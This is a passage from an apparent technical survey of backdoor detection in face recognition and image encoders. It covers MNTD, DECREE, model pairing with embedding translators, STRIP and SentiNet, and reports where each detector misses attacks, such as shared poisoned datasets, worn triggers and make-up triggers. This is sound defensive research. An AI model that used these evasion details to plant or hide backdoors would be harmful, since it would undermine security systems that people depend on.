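The version trained on clean models did no better than guessing on some tasks but scored almost 1.00 on one test with electricity records. Unnervik and Marcel's detector also learns only from clean models, though it uses their weights instead of their outputs. Its performance also dropped from perfect to poor when the task changed.

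All the reference backdoors used to train the full version of MNTD came from poisoned data, but it also detected backdoors planted by retraining a finished model in the style of TrojanNN, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It did less well on architectures absent from the reference set, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.90 when Xu and colleagues tested it on models that distinguish dogs from cats. *ArcGen* (2025) also reports that learned detectors generalise poorly to new architectures. It proposes training the detector to extract similar features from models with similar backdoors but different designs, and evaluates this on 16,896 models.

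MNTD's reference models can be much less accurate than the model being examined. Xu and colleagues trained them on 2% of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models being tested, yet the meta-classifier still detected backdoors. A buyer who can't train a good model could therefore use MNTD, but not Unnervik and Marcel's method.

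Training the reference models still takes a long time. Each digit model took 12 seconds, so preparing the detector took about 14 hours, though it could then check a model in less than 3 milliseconds. Larger models take much longer to train. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) cites 48 hours to create one backdoored image encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings. If a clean encoder took as long, training all 4,096 reference models on a single machine would take more than 22 years. MNTD also did well on digits and small photographs with only 256 reference models, and using that many would cut the time for encoders to about 17 months.

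Xu and colleagues did not test face recognition, and adapting MNTD to it would require changes to the method as well as computing time. Only the angles between embeddings matter, so two clean extractors can place the same face in quite different directions. The defender would probably have to use the pairwise similarities between the test images' embeddings (45 for ten images) instead of the embeddings themselves.

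The reference set would also need to include one-to-one backdoors, which are hard to plant. At the 39% success rate in Unnervik's larger experiment, producing 2,048 working examples would take more than 5,000 attempts. Even then, ten test images might show no sign of a backdoor that responds to one unknown person.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the multi-year TrojAI programme to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when a reference set was available, but it did much worse on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

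### Searching for a pattern that makes embeddings collapse

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches for backdoor triggers in general image encoders without needing class names. It looks for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of unrelated images nearly identical.

They first showed how strong this effect of a backdoor can be by measuring the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without a trigger.

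| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The attacker had trained the encoder to place every triggered image next to one target image, so the triggered images also ended up next to each other. DECREE takes advantage of this without having to know the target. In the notation used earlier for adding a trigger, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that solve this problem:

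minimise the size of m, while keeping the average similarity between the altered images above 0.99

This search follows gradients through the encoder, so the defender needs access to the weights. The defender then divides the size of the mask by the largest size possible for an image of that shape, and treats a result below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. On a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, that cutoff would correspond to a solid patch of about 35 by 35 pixels.

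Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It wrongly flagged two clean encoders (1.8%) and missed three backdoored ones (0.9%). In all three misses, the attacker had aimed the trigger at a set of captions instead of a single image, so the embeddings of the triggered images clustered less tightly.

DECREE's search took less than 20 seconds on an encoder for small images. Neural Cleanse took 5 to 10 minutes on the same encoders, plus about an hour to train a classifier for it to examine. DECREE also worked with as few as 50 images, and with images from a different dataset than the encoder's own, so a buyer of a face extractor could probably run the search with any public collection of faces.

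The recovered pattern was usually much smaller than the real trigger. A white square covering 9.8% of the image gave a score of 0.037, and one covering 19.1% gave 0.049. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns only part of the trigger. If so, DECREE might detect backdoors triggered by fairly large objects, such as sunglasses. But colour made a surprising difference, with green and purple squares scoring about 0.08, close to the cutoff.

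These results apply to strong backdoors with a fixed patch. For attacks aimed at an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, DECREE missed two attacks that both scored about 0.23. One worked less than 10% of the time, and the other used a trigger that spread across the whole image.

Feng and colleagues also tested adding a classification layer to an encoder so that Neural Cleanse could examine it. They planted a backdoor aimed at a picture of the digit 1, then trained three classifiers on top of the encoder. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the digit classifier, which scored 2.18 against a cutoff of 2. It missed the backdoor in the classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects, which scored 1.49 and 1.23. The test covered only one encoder, which was not a face encoder, but it suggests that with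 a classification layer built from enrolled users, Neural Cleanse would often miss a backdoor aimed at someone who had not enrolled.

### Later probes of embedding models

Since then, work on encoders has mostly concerned general-purpose models, especially CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a trigger for each class in a CLIP classifier and reports better results than adapted versions of older trigger searches across ten datasets. It looks for a backdoor in the text prompts that a user adds to the model, while the image encoder remains intact. Like Neural Cleanse, it needs a list of classes because it searches class by class.

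*DEFUSE* (2026) describes other recent methods, which make up for missing classes by grouping an encoder's embeddings into clusters and treating the clusters as labels. They then apply detectors designed for labelled data. With faces, the clusters would correspond roughly to people, so a defender could use the older detectors on unlabelled photographs. But if none of those photographs contained the trigger, no cluster would mark the part of the embedding space where the attacker had gathered the triggered faces.

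Other researchers no longer try to judge the whole model in advance. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that many organisations use a CLIP encoder without access to its weights or gradients, which rules out DECREE. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) alters each incoming image step by step and checks for a sudden jump in its embedding.

Two recent papers deal with face recognition. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) presents a method that checks images for triggers, while Raj and colleagues examine the network itself. They aim to detect whether a face recognition network has a backdoor with a natural, physical trigger and, if it does, to identify the trigger.

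### Which face backdoors would cause a collapse?

None of DECREE's 444 test encoders was a face recognition model, so its value for faces can only be inferred. It seems most likely to detect an all-to-one backdoor planted with false labels. In such models, Le Roux and colleagues found that images of different people almost always matched when both carried the trigger, and DECREE looks for this kind of collapse. Their models trained with random labels behaved in much the same way. In both cases, a defender could search for the pattern before any insider had enrolled.

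However, DECREE's settings would need to change. At a match threshold of 0.4, a trigger that raised the similarity between strangers to 0.7 would let an attacker match as someone else, but it would not meet DECREE's requirement of 0.99. The search might then need a much larger pattern to reach 0.99, in which case the backdoored model would pass as clean. Lowering the requirement would catch more backdoors, but it would also make small patterns easier to find in clean models.

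Clean face extractors may trigger such false alarms. The optimised mask described earlier is meant to make different wearers match in an untampered model. DECREE can avoid flagging a clean model with a pattern like this only if the pattern is clearly larger than those it finds in backdoored models.

TrojAI also found that models develop accidental weaknesses that behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. A face extractor might learn to rely on a hat that one person wears in every training photograph. A defender could first run the search on several trusted face extractors to set a cutoff, which would take far less computation than training reference models.

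Backdoors planted with true labels would be harder to find, since the small patch that Le Roux and colleagues planted this way succeeded at most 7% of the time, and DECREE missed an attack of similar strength on a general encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes how to train an encoder to collapse only for the exact trigger, so a search like DECREE's has little to guide it.

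The original master-face backdoor uses the attacker's own face as the trigger, so there is no patch to reconstruct. A tester could compare many faces with one another and look for one that matches almost everybody, but this would work only if the test collection included the attacker. Weight edits tied to one or two people pose the same problem, although checking the last layer's singular values may expose the simpler ones.

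A one-to-one backdoor has a trigger, but it would probably not produce a collapse. Suppose a defender runs the search on 128 photographs of different people, one of which happens to show the impostor. The photographs form 8,128 pairs, and the impostor appears in only 127 of them. Even the true trigger would change the similarity of only those 127 pairs, and only slightly. It moves the impostor's embedding to the victim's position, which is about as far from the other 127 people's embeddings as the impostor's was.

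The defender could instead take one person at a time and search for a small pattern that moves all of that person's photographs to the same new place in the embedding space. At 20 seconds per search, covering the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace would take about 59 hours. This is far quicker than trying every pair, because the defender doesn't need to specify a victim, but it would cover only people whose photographs the defender had. An adversarial pattern can have the same effect on a clean extractor, so finding a small pattern would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the model's embeddings with those of a second model avoids this search, but can reveal the backdoor only once the impostor presents the trigger.

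## Can two models expose a backdoor by disagreeing?

With model pairing, the operator waits for the attacker to activate a one-to-one backdoor instead of searching for it in advance. The operator gives each image to two face recognition models. On an ordinary photograph of Lee, both models should recognise Lee. If he wears the trigger, the backdoored model computes an embedding like Atkinson's while the other model still computes one like Lee's, so the two disagree.

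Unnervik and colleagues proposed using disagreement between two models as a run-time check for backdoors in open-set models in 2024. The check uses only the models' embeddings, so black-box access is enough. Unnervik argues in his thesis that a backdoor is a supply-chain attack, and that getting two models through separate supply chains removes the reliance on a single one. In principle, neither model has to be clean, as long as they don't both contain the same backdoor.

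### Translating one model's embeddings

With closed-set models, the operator could simply check whether both gave the same name. Embeddings are harder to compare because two models can place the same face in quite different directions. Unnervik and colleagues therefore add a translator, a single layer that converts the embeddings of one model (the probe) into the space of the other (the reference):

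e' = We + c

Here e is the probe's embedding, W is a table of weights and c is a list of numbers the layer adds at the end. For two models with 512-number embeddings, W has 262,144 entries. The operator computes the cosine similarity between e' and the reference model's embedding of the same image, and flags the image if the similarity is below a threshold. Either model can take either role and either can have the backdoor, so the reference model is not assumed to be trusted.

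For example, suppose that only the probe has a backdoor, and that the reference model arranges faces in two dimensions just as the probe does, but turned by 90 degrees. Then c is zero and W maps every embedding (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Image | Probe | Probe, translated | Reference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Lee with the trigger | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

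The probe normally places Atkinson at (0, 1), and the trigger moves Lee there. The trigger doesn't change the reference model's embedding of Lee, so the similarity drops from 1 to 0.

Without the translator, the check would give the wrong answer both times. The untranslated embeddings of Lee's ordinary photograph, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of 0, so the operator would flag it. With the trigger, both models output (0, 1), so the similarity is 1 and the attack would pass.

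### Why a single layer is enough

One linear layer might not be able to convert between two face recognition networks' embeddings, because each network computes them in many nonlinear steps. The best evidence on this comes from *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021), which tested ten ready-made face recognition models. The models covered five architectures, and their training sets ranged from 500,000 to 17 million images. The researchers fitted a linear map for each of the 90 ordered pairs of models, using 11,856 images from IJB-C, a public test collection. They then matched faces across models by comparing one image's embedding from the first model with another image's embedding from the second.

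| Comparison | Average share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| Both embeddings from one model | 96% |
| Two models, linear map | 95% |
| Two models, rotation only | 91% |

The rotation result suggests why translation works. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angles between embeddings, so the same faces still match. If two models learn roughly the same arrangement of faces, they differ mostly by a rotation. McNeely-White and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends largely on the task and much less on the architecture or dataset.

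Shared labels can't be the whole reason that face models trained on the same people resemble each other. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found linear maps between face models even though some had trained on entirely different people.

Embeddings translate poorly between some pairs of models, though. The weaker model usually limits the pair's accuracy, and the maps lose more accuracy at stricter match thresholds. One large network performed very well alone but translated badly into three smaller ones. Its training used a random 10% of the identities each time it computed the loss, which may have made it arrange faces slightly differently. A poor translation makes the models disagree about honest users' faces, so an operator would have to test each pair before relying on it.

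McNeely-White and colleagues also fitted maps between two models they had no access to, using only embeddings that other participants in a US military research programme had computed from the same images. This supports the claim that black-box access is enough. Such maps also create a privacy risk, because someone who steals unnamed embeddings from one system could translate them and look up the names in another.

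### Fitting the translator

To train the translator, Unnervik and colleagues ran both models on the same photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of about 70,000 faces without names. They chose a collection that neither model had trained on because a buyer may not know or have the original training data. For each photograph, training adjusts W and c to reduce the angle between the translated embedding and the reference model's embedding.

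The translator stopped improving after about 100 batches of 128 images, or roughly 13,000 in total. This took seconds on one consumer graphics card, far less time than training the clean networks for Unnervik and Marcel's weight-based detector.

A translator fitted to a backdoored model probably does not learn to hide the backdoor. It applies the same W and c to every face, so it has little room to learn an exception for the impostor with the trigger, a checkerboard, on his cheek. The FFHQ photographs are also unlikely to include him wearing it.

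If the operator restricts the translator to a rotation, a formula gives the best one without any training. Scale every embedding to length 1. Let A be a table whose rows are the probe's embeddings of some photographs, and B a table with the reference model's embeddings of the same photographs in the same order. Then compute:

C = AᵀB = UΣVᵀ

R = UDVᵀ

The first line combines the two tables into C and splits it using singular value decomposition. U and V only rotate or reflect the space, and Σ holds the amounts by which C stretches it. The second line removes the stretching by replacing those amounts with 1s, except that the last entry of D becomes −1 if R would otherwise produce a mirror image. Multiplying a row of A by R then translates that embedding.

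In the two-dimensional example, with ordinary photographs of Lee and Atkinson, the rows of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rows of B are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). C is then already a 90-degree rotation, so the formula recovers the translator from just two photographs.

A rotation preserves every angle, so two people whom the probe separates well are just as far apart after translation. Flipping R across its diagonal gives the translator for the opposite direction. A rotation also needs fewer examples to fit, because in 512 dimensions it has 130,816 free values, about half as many as an unrestricted W. When McNeely-White and colleagues fitted rotations to only 256 images, many pairs performed almost as well as with all 11,856.

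However, rotations matched faces less accurately than unrestricted maps, and the formula assumes that both embeddings have the same length. Unnervik and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix but use the trained layer in their experiments, so it is unclear whether a rotation would detect backdoors as well as that layer does.

### What the pairs detected and missed

Unnervik and colleagues tested pairs made from two kinds of model. One was a ready-made model from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project. They understood it to be a small network trained on 42 million photographs of 600,000 people. The other kind was FaceNet, which they trained on CASIA-WebFace with and without one-to-one backdoors.

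The study kept only the backdoored FaceNets that met its 80% standard on all four measures, which left 23 networks with the large checkerboard trigger and 6 with the small square. The small trigger was hard to plant, so it took more experiments and up to 500 training passes through the data instead of the usual 100.

They set three thresholds for each pair, at which it would flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean FFHQ faces, and then tested it on photographs of the impostor wearing the trigger. The table gives the miss rates, with the probe before the arrow and the reference after it.

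| Pair | Large trigger, 0.1% | Large, 1% | Large, 5% | Small trigger, 0.1% | Small, 1% | Small, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet → InsightFace | 91.25% | 49.30% | 12.78% | 77.17% | 32.38% | 6.55% |
| InsightFace → backdoored FaceNet | 75.60% | 36.63% | 1.93% | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| Backdoored FaceNet → clean FaceNet | 43.31% | 1.54% | 0.00% | 36.96% | 13.21% | 4.43% |
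| Clean FaceNet → backdoored FaceNet | 14.48% | 0.56% | 0.00% | 47.40% | 11.10% | 4.22% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 76.53% | 31.17% | 1.99% | 42.88% | 12.24% | 3.61% |

At the 1% setting, the average miss rate over all ten results is 22.13%. At 0.1%, it rises to about 59%, which Unnervik and colleagues consider unusable. At 5%, it falls to about 4%, though this setting would stop one honest traveller in twenty at a gate.

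Unnervik and colleagues recommend combining models from separate suppliers, but the 22% average is too optimistic for that use. The closest test pairs FaceNet with InsightFace, which differ in both architecture and training data. At the 1% setting, those pairs missed 32% to 49% of triggered images. Pairs of a clean and a backdoored FaceNet, which share an architecture and a dataset, missed 0.6% to 13%.

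The likely reason is that similar models agree more closely on faces without a trigger. Suppose 99% of photographs without a trigger score above 0.7 when the operator pairs two FaceNets, but only above 0.3 when one of the models is InsightFace. A triggered photograph that scores 0.5 would then raise an alarm with the first pair but not with the second. Using two very different models makes a shared backdoor less likely, but it also makes a backdoor in one of them harder to detect.

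### False alarms in clean pairs

Unnervik and colleagues also showed triggered photographs to a clean FaceNet paired with InsightFace. Neither model had a backdoor, so every alarm was false.

| Pair | Large trigger, 1% | Large, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace → clean FaceNet | 4.17% | 31.10% | 1.67% | 29.17% |
| Clean FaceNet → InsightFace | 2.01% | 26.85% | 0.00% | 13.33% |

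The pairs raised no false alarms at the 0.1% setting and few at 1%. But at the setting meant to flag 5% of honest faces, they flagged 13% to 31% of these images.

The checkerboard may cause some of these alarms by hiding part of the cheek, which could affect the two models differently. But the small square hides very little, and 29% of images with it still set off alarms in one direction. The choice of photographs may matter more. The researchers set the thresholds on FFHQ, a collection of high-quality portraits, but took the triggered images from CASIA-WebFace, whose photographs come from all over the internet. The two models may agree less about those photographs, with or without a trigger.

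The low miss rates at the 5% setting are hard to interpret because the pair might have flagged many of the same images without any backdoor. Scores for untriggered CASIA-WebFace photographs would settle the question. Unnervik's released code saves these scores, but the published tables leave them out. The 1% results are more reliable evidence that the backdoor itself caused the disagreement. An operator can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on images from the camera that the system will use.

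The direction of translation also affects the results. Translating FaceNet into InsightFace's space caused fewer false alarms in clean pairs than the reverse, but it missed more attacks with the large trigger. Unnervik and colleagues suggest using a translator in each direction and combining the two scores, but they have not yet tried this.

### Are effective backdoors easier to detect?

Unnervik and colleagues attribute some of the misses to poor backdoors. They argue that a better backdoor places the impostor closer to the victim, which increases the disagreement with the other model and makes the attack easier to detect. To estimate how a perfect backdoor would score, they gave the two models in a pair photographs of different people. The scores were clearly lower than when both models received the same photograph, and the two sets of scores overlapped little.

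Plots of individual networks offer some support. In one network with an effective backdoor, the triggered photographs moved towards the victim and most of them got low scores. In a network with a weak backdoor, the triggered photographs ended up farther from the victim, and even the victim's own photographs did not form a cluster. The attack would probably fail on such a network, so counting its backdoor as a miss makes the detection method look worse than it is.

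However, the miss rates don't clearly support the argument. The large trigger was easier to detect than the small one when the pair included a clean FaceNet, but harder or about the same at the 1% setting when the pair included InsightFace, even though the large trigger had been much easier to plant.

The argument also has a gap, because an attacker does not need a perfect backdoor. Suppose Lee and Atkinson are at right angles in the embedding space, and the trigger moves Lee to a point between them, 50 degrees from his usual position and 40 degrees from Atkinson's. The similarity to Atkinson is then 0.77, well above a match threshold of 0.4. The similarity to Lee's usual position is still 0.64, so even with a perfect translator, a pair that flags scores below 0.5 would not raise an alarm. The attack success rate that Unnervik and colleagues measured cannot rule this out. It measures how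 often the classification head output the victim's identity from the training list, and here the head would output Atkinson's because he is closer.

The most useful missing number is therefore the share of undetected images that would match the victim in a working system, because it affects how many attackers would get through. If that share is low, the method is safer than the 49% miss rate suggests.

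The network with the effective backdoor also disagreed with InsightFace about ordinary photographs of the impostor, though by less than when the trigger was present. The pair might therefore flag the impostor even without the trigger. Repeated alarms for one person would give an operator a reason to investigate, although they could also occur for someone whom the models simply handle poorly.

### When both models have the same backdoor

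According to Unnervik and colleagues, an attacker could defeat the method only by planting the same backdoor in both models, with the same trigger, impostor and victim. They consider this difficult because the operator can get the models from different providers.

But different providers may use the same data. If an attacker poisons a public collection of photographs and two companies train on it, both models can learn the same backdoor without the attacker contacting either company. In the two-dimensional example, the translated probe embedding of Lee with the trigger is (−1, 0). If the reference model has the same backdoor, it also outputs (−1, 0), where it normally places Atkinson. The similarity is 1, so the operator sees nothing unusual.

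Shared datasets are common. The ten models that McNeely-White and colleagues tested were trained on five datasets, and six of the 45 possible pairs shared one. Two providers might also start from the same public extractor and fine-tune it separately. The experiment with Swedish traffic signs showed that a backdoor can survive retraining. Buying from two companies is therefore not enough, and an operator should also ask each one what data and starting weights it used.

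Unnervik and colleagues tested pairs in which each FaceNet had a different backdoor. With the large trigger, the miss rate at the 1% setting was 31%, compared with less than 2% when one of the FaceNets was clean. They don't explain this increase, which did not occur with the small trigger. Both networks had learned to respond to a checkerboard, although for different people, and this may have affected their scores. They did not test a pair trained on the same poisoned photographs, which would be a much harder test.

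All-to-one backdoors might behave differently, because a poisoned identity made up of many people's triggered faces has no natural place among real faces. Two models trained on it separately could put it in places that don't correspond after translation, so they might disagree even though both contain the backdoor. Only an experiment could show whether this happens.

### Gaps in the tests

The experiments support a narrower claim than the method's design suggests. Only FaceNet had a backdoor, and the researchers used a single clean copy of FaceNet and a single copy of InsightFace. Results could differ for a backdoored InsightFace model, or for two large modern extractors whose outputs agree more closely on ordinary faces. Unnervik and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. No independent group appears to have repeated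 the experiments, although the code is public.

The researchers also planted every backdoor by poisoning data and added both triggers digitally, at a fixed position. They say the method makes no assumption about the type of backdoor or trigger, and its design doesn't limit it to one-to-one backdoors or digital patches. But real sunglasses or a bandana would cover more of the face than a small square, which could cause more disagreement in a clean pair. To keep false alarms down, the operator might have to lower the threshold and accept more misses.

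It would also be useful to test this method on models with edited weights. The edit that stops one person from matching their own photographs scatters that person's embeddings, so a second model would probably disagree strongly. The edit that makes two people match each other could be harder to detect. In the earlier example with people at (1, 0) and (0, 1), it moves both to (0.5, 0.5), which still has a similarity of 0.71 to each original position.

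Unnervik's thesis and an early version of the paper list clean data as not required for model pairing, but a later version lists it as required. The later version is right in practice, since the operator needs ordinary face photographs to train the translator and set the threshold. This requirement is small, since any public collection of faces will do.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that two models disagree about an image, but not which one is wrong. Unnervik and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that two networks take more computation to run than one and that the weaker model limits the pair's performance. If the operator trusts one of the models, they can suspect the other. A third model could also help identify the wrong one by majority vote, which Unnervik and colleagues suggest for future work.

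The flagged image is still useful evidence because it probably contains the trigger. The operator can also search the gallery with each model's embedding. If one search returns Lee and the other returns Atkinson, one of them is probably the impostor and the other the victim. An outsider trying to enter a building may not be in the gallery, in which case only the backdoored model would find a match, revealing both the victim and which model is backdoored. The researchers recommend saving the image for examination and taking the pair of models out of use if its behaviour looks suspicious.

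If the models agree, the system can continue with the embedding from the more accurate model or with an average of the two.

An operator who can enrol everyone in two separate systems could do without the translator and let a person in only if both systems match them to the same record. This simpler check should also block a partial backdoor like the one in the example above, because the clean model would still have to mistake Lee for Atkinson by itself. However, an honest user has to match their old photograph in both systems, and either one may reject them because the lighting is different or they have aged. Model pairing avoids this by comparing two embeddings of the same photograph. It can also check a new image before the person has enrolled, which could help catch an insider who enrols while wearing a trigger. Unnervik and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, so it is hard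 to say how much the translator adds for an operator who could use either.

### Related ways to compare models

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) compares models in a different way. It describes a consumer protection authority that supplies training data to a company and later examines the model it gets back. The authority knows the architecture and the rest of the training recipe, so it can train its own pool of models and measure how far the company's model is from them on test inputs. Like Unnervik and Marcel's detector, this method could detect a backdoor before anyone uses the model, but it requires knowing how the company trained it.

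*From Detection to Correction* takes a majority vote at run time among models that process both images and text to decide whether a face image contains a trigger. These models look for the trigger itself, so the method doesn't need a second face recognition model or a translator.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea during training. A client who rents computers from several cloud providers repeats some training steps on more than one of them and compares the resulting changes to the model. Planting a backdoor requires substantially different changes from clean training, so a dishonest provider stands out as long as some of the others are honest. This protects a client whose data is clean, but it can't detect poison already in the client's photographs, because the honest providers will all train on it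 and produce matching changes.

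## Can a face carrying a trigger be caught when it is presented?

Model pairing needs a second recognition model to check each image the camera takes. Other run-time methods need only the model already in use. Some alter the image and check how the model's output changes, while others look for the trigger in the image itself.

### Blending the image with other photographs

The trigger for an all-to-one backdoor works on any face, so it should keep working when the rest of the image changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggers. It blends each incoming image with a series of clean ones and runs the blends through the model. If the image is an ordinary photograph of Lee, the model's confidence in any one identity should be low. If Lee is wearing the trigger, the model should keep identifying the blends as Atkinson.

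STRIP measures the model's uncertainty as entropy, averaged over N blends:

H = −(1/N) × sum of yₙᵢ × log₂(yₙᵢ) over every blend n and every person i

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to person i for blend n. If the model gives one person 100% for each blend, H is 0. With four possible people, H reaches its maximum of 2 when each person gets 25% for every blend.

Suppose the operator makes two blends of an ordinary photograph. For the first, the model gives two people 50% each, an entropy of 1. For the second, it gives all four people 25%, an entropy of 2, so the average is 1.5. For a photograph with the trigger, the model gives Atkinson 99% and one other person 1% on both blends, and the average is about 0.08. If the operator flags averages below 0.5, only the triggered photograph is flagged.

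The formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether its answer changes from one blend to the next. If a model confidently identified every blend as a different person, H would also be close to 0. The method therefore relies on blending to make the model uncertain when there is no trigger.

The operator can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by measuring the entropy of clean images and choosing a value that only 1% of them fall below. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, clean images averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images fell below it. Gao and colleagues ran five such tests on digits, colour photographs and traffic signs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of the tests and missed 1.85% of them in the fifth.

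STRIP also takes little computing time. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and preparing and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying the original image. The method needs the model's class probabilities but not its weights.

### Worn triggers and make-up

Those triggers were all digital patterns. Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP on their closed-set face models with real objects as triggers, setting the threshold to flag 5% of clean images.

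| Trigger | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 59% |
| White tape | 61% |
| Bandana | 61% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 66% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 79% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 89% |

One proposed explanation for why STRIP misses physical triggers is that a real object fades when STRIP blends it with another photograph, while a bright digital pattern stays visible. Fading may not be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues caught 99.9% of images with a trigger that was already 90% transparent before blending. But they had trained their model on that faint trigger, whereas the face models had learned the objects at full strength. An operator could preserve the trigger by giving the incoming image more weight in the blend. That would also make an honest user's face easier to recognise, which lowers the entropy of the model's predictions and brings it closer to the threshold at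 which STRIP flags an image.

Make-up can be even harder to detect. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained a network to copy make-up from a reference photograph onto another face. They alternated between training this network and training the face recognition model, so that faces with the added make-up came to resemble the victim in the model's internal values. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on average in models covering 62 people and 99.8% in models covering 270. Both rates are far higher than those of the make-up filter described earlier.

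STRIP's entropy scores for clean faces and faces with make-up overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. One likely reason is that the attack picks the most suitable reference photograph for each training image, so the poisoned faces don't all carry the same pattern. However, Sun and colleagues applied the make-up digitally, and a person using real cosmetics might not be able to reproduce it closely enough to trigger the backdoor.

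One-to-one backdoors are hard for STRIP to detect whatever the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that worked for seven of ten classes and concluded that STRIP can't reliably detect triggers limited to certain classes unless the defender already has examples of them. A backdoor that works only for Lee should be even harder to detect, because it needs his face as well as the trigger, and blending his photograph with other people's obscures his face.

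### Testing the region behind a decision

Instead of blending the whole image, a defender can cut out the part that decided the model's answer and try it on other people. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, do this in four steps:

1. A technique called Grad-CAM uses the model's gradients to draw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced its answer. This requires white-box access.
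2. The heatmap often covers both the trigger and the face. SentiNet therefore draws heatmaps for other likely answers and removes the areas they share with the first.
3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many now get the same answer as the suspicious image.
4. It pastes random noise in the same shape onto those photographs and records the model's average confidence.

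The last step is necessary because a large region can change the answer just by hiding the face. Suppose a region containing the checkerboard makes the model identify 95 of the 100 people as Atkinson, while noise in the same place leaves the model's confidence at 90%. The pattern itself must be responsible, so SentiNet flags the image. A region with Lee's eyes and nose might make the model identify 60 people as Lee, but if noise there cuts the confidence to 30%, the image passes. SentiNet learns from clean images which combinations of these two numbers are normal.

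Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the closed-set face model from the TrojanNN attack, with the square trigger in the corner of 400 photographs. The trigger fooled the model in 368 of them, and SentiNet caught 365 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs. On a backdoored traffic-sign model, SentiNet missed about 15% of successful attacks and flagged 13% of clean images. They attribute these higher error rates to coarser heatmaps.

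The estimated delay is 2.5 seconds per image, assuming faster code for one step. That might be acceptable at an office door, but not for searching live video of a crowd.

Unlike methods that inspect the model for a backdoor, SentiNet can also catch adversarial patches, which fool a model nobody has tampered with. It caught 333 of 338 successful attacks with such a patch. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it caught the patch in 93.7% of frames but raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the frames without one. Chou and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several frames, which would suit a border gate because its camera can take many pictures of each traveller.

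SentiNet assumes a small trigger in one place. A sunglasses trigger would probably evade it, because noise over the eyes also lowers the model's confidence, so the glasses would look like an ordinary obstruction. Sun and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted a patch trigger but not their make-up trigger. They didn't run the rest of SentiNet, but its later steps can do little if the first one selects the wrong region. A one-to-one trigger would also go undetected, since pasting it onto other people has no effect.

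### Replacing the class with an embedding

Both methods start from a class prediction, which an open-set model doesn't give. For STRIP, the natural replacement is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the blends:

S = average of similarity(eᵢ, eⱼ) over every pair of blends i and j

If the trigger overrides the rest of the image, the blends' embeddings should cluster and S should be high. Le Roux and colleagues' results make this plausible for all-to-one backdoors, provided the trigger survives blending. But every blend also contains the same incoming face, so S would be fairly high for honest users too. The operator would have to measure S on clean photographs to find out how much room is left above those values for a threshold.

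SentiNet could use the gallery record that the image matched. The heatmap would show which regions contributed most to the similarity, and the pasting test would count how many other people now match that record. The noise test would check whether those people still match their own records. Enrolment has no earlier record to use, but the test could compare the altered photographs with the new image's own embedding, which might catch an insider who enrols wearing the trigger.

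Neither paper tests such a version. Gao and colleagues used classifiers with 10 or 43 classes, and SentiNet's face model had a fixed list of people. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to other kinds of input but still measures the entropy of predicted classes. BackdoorIDS looks for sudden changes in embeddings, so the general idea is workable. However, it is unknown how well it would separate clean faces from triggered ones.

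### Asking vision-language models to find the trigger

A defender can look for the trigger in the photograph itself, without using the recognition model's output. TrueBiometric, the method in *From Detection to Correction*, sends each image to five vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words. It prompts them to look for suspicious details, such as stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted glasses or grainy noise, and flags the image if at least three models report one. The check works the same way for open-set and closed-set systems because it never uses an embedding or a class.

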